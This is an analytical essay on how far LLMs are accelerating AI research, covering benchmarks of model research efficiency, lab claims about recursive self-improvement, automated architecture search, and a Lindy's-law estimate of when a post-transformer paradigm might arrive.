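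Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing about 17 hours of computation to match what they achieved in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months.

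The tasks also gave clear, fast feedback, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. But those experts had known how their work would be scored, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

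Tests of judgement show a similar weakness. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rates the newest models as borderline above its bar on this kind of task, whereas models from a year ago were clearly below it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for a coin toss.

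### Faster coding and faster progress

The labs disagree about how much this has sped up their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days. People still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

The largest estimate comes from Anthropic, which gave METR unusual access to its internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as capabilities improving about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with AI's own research probably accounting for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),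 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements may be compatible if he was also counting gains from model-written training data, which can improve a model without saving its developers any time. He may also have overstated the effect.

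AI can write most of the code without speeding up overall progress much. Suppose a project takes 100 days: 40 to write code, 40 to run experiments, and 20 to choose the problem and interpret the results. If an LLM makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. If the LLM also makes the experiments 2.3 times as efficient by choosing them better, the project takes about 41 days. Almost half of that time is then the 20 days of human judgement, the part LLMs are weakest at.

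### Can LLMs leave their own paradigm?

To design a new kind of AI system, language models would need to do more than speed up research along existing lines. In November, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

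Jaffe and Sherburn also found that the submissions reused a lot of existing work. They had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the submissions by how new their methods were. Most of the better ones combined published techniques, and a few modified one. None contained a major component that was missing from the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. This is therefore weak evidence that models are less original than people, at least when people have 40 hours of computation and a score to improve.

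New combinations of existing parts can also matter a great deal. Attention and most of the transformer's other parts had appeared in earlier papers. The designers' boldest step was to remove the recurrent layers that attention had previously supplemented. The transformer might well have counted as modified existing work under Jaffe and Sherburn's classification.

LLM-based systems have already found better model designs in small-scale experiments. ASI-Arch, which Yixiu Liu and colleagues introduced in July 2025, used LLMs to propose new forms of linear attention, write the code, train small networks and analyse the results. After 1,773 experiments and about 20,000 GPU-hours, it had found 106 designs that beat its human-designed baseline. The gains were modest, the networks were tiny by commercial standards, and roughly half the ideas came from published papers. All 106 designs were language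 models that learned from text, so a successor built this way would have a new architecture but still depend on human data.

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has improved the training of a commercial model. It has Gemini models rewrite a program, scores each version automatically, and keeps the best ones for further changes. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had made one operation used to train Gemini 23% faster, cutting the total training time by 1%. LLMs thus slightly improved the process that produces their successors, but within the existing paradigm.

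Adam Marblestone told Transformer that scaling wouldn't have to solve continual learning by itself, because a scaled-up model "might invent a way to solve continual learning". But he thinks moving beyond the current paradigm will be too hard for LLMs any time soon. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts somewhat against Marblestone's doubt, because much research had relied on that hypothesis. However, a program could check that work, and one did check OpenAI's proof. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall without a way to evaluate general intelligence that keeps up with it. A new paradigm makes this harder, because its early versions may be worse than the systems they will eventually replace. Suppose a new design has a loss of 3.2 in small tests, compared with 3.0 for a transformer, but with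 a thousand times the compute it would reach 2.2, compared with the transformer's 2.4. An automated search that ranks designs by small tests would discard it. People make the same mistake, but a few stubborn researchers kept working on neural networks during the decades when they were out of favour. An automated lab would also need some reason to keep working on designs that do worse at first.

### When the next paradigm might arrive

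Scott Alexander's forecast on Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb, to give a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years. It does not address who will make the discovery. The law follows from the assumption that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in a paradigm's lifespan.

Let T be the paradigm's age and L its total lifespan. By assumption, the fraction T/L is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A successor arrives within the next t years if L is no more than T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of this is:

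P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

If P is one quarter, then 4t = T + t, so t = T/3. If P is one half, then t = T. The transformer is nine years old, and modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, is 16.

| Chance of an equally big advance | Years from now | After the transformer | After deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | T/3 | 3 years | 5.3 years |
| 50% | T | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 3T | 27 years | 48 years |
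| 90% | 9T | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean AGI is safely far away, since even an advance as big as deep learning has a one-in-four chance of arriving by about 2031. The last two rows show that the rule also leaves a one-in-four chance that nothing as big as the transformer comes along for 27 years.

The rule would fit any history. On Alexander's list, 43 years passed between networks with several layers in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. The next advance came within T years for anyone who applied the rule in the second half of that period, but not for anyone who applied it in the first half. The rule's even chance was therefore right half the time, as it would have been for a gap of four years or four hundred, so we can't learn from the past whether the present gap is typical.

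The result also depends on what counts as a paradigm. Alexander's list also includes models that reason step by step, which date from 2024, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within eight months. The next big advance may not be the one that AGI requires, or AGI may require two advances.

A more serious problem is that the rule is based on calendar time, although discoveries come from research. Suppose the amount of AI research has grown by 25% a year since 2017 and continues to do so. Applying the rule to total research instead of years would bring the 25% chance forward from 3 years to 1.1, and the 50% chance from 9 years to 2.8. This assumes that a year of a researcher's work is as likely as ever to produce a breakthrough, but the easiest ideas may be gone. Alexander argues that growth in research and the increasing difficulty of finding ideas usually cancel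 out, so the time between advances stays about constant. He expects faster progress this time because the field has grown so quickly and AI will contribute, so he treats the rule's estimate as an upper bound on the wait. That is too confident. He may be right if LLMs can search for new paradigms, but on present evidence they are mainly good at improving the existing one.

Alexander also expects a new paradigm to spread quickly once someone finds it. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the big computers now exist. He says labs won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still turn more compute into better results. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, after which progress resumes at the old rate. This requires one of those alternatives to work, and in the 43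 years before deep learning, researchers had plenty of proposals but also long periods of disappointment.

### What keeps labs with the transformer

The industry has spent nine years fitting its equipment to the transformer. GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, work best when multiplying large tables of numbers, which is nearly all that transformers do. In 2020, the computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available chips, even if another idea is better. If a transformer uses 40% of a chip's capacity and a new design uses only 10%, the new design must learn as much from a quarter as many calculations to match the transformer. Mamba had a mild form of this problem. In 2024, its designers reworked it around the multiplications that GPUs do well, which made its central operation two to eight times faster. A design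 that needs brain-like hardware is harder to adapt to GPUs.

Existing software and staff experience add to the advantage. Engineers have written fast code for attention and learned which settings keep a large training run stable. With a new architecture, they would have to redo much of this work, and failed runs are expensive.

LLM companies can also pay for research partly from sales, while most of their challengers depend on investors. Transformer reports that World Labs raised $1 billion this year and Odyssey $310 million, and AMI Labs raised its billion without any plans to earn revenue. But research with LLMs is expensive. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would spend $5.75 million over 250 working days. The companies that make the agents don't have to pay the retail price, and they can use stronger models that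 they haven't released, so for now companies that sell LLMs have the best automated researchers.

These companies still look for new architectures because even a small saving is worth a lot to them. If a company spends $10 billion a year running its models, a design that does the same work with 20% less computation saves $2 billion. Attention is an obvious target because it takes a lot of computation on long texts. A company also has to worry that a rival will find something better first. It can limit the risk of trying new designs by testing them on small networks while its main product stays a transformer. Alexander is therefore probably right about the labs' biggest training runs but not about their research as a whole.

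The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, to study new architectures. It takes this as a sign that the transformer's position is less secure. The hire is weaker evidence that language models will be replaced. Some of Shazeer's best-known later work made transformers run more efficiently, and an architecture that replaced them could still learn from the same text. A company with a profitable language model has good reason to prefer a replacement that can reuse its data and, if possible, its weights.

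LLMs may gradually weaken the advantage in software. Genewein and colleagues mention a case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Writing fast code for an unfamiliar kind of network is harder, and it resembles the inference work that OpenAI's agents fail three times out of four. New chips would take longer still, because a factory would have to make them even if an LLM could design them quickly.
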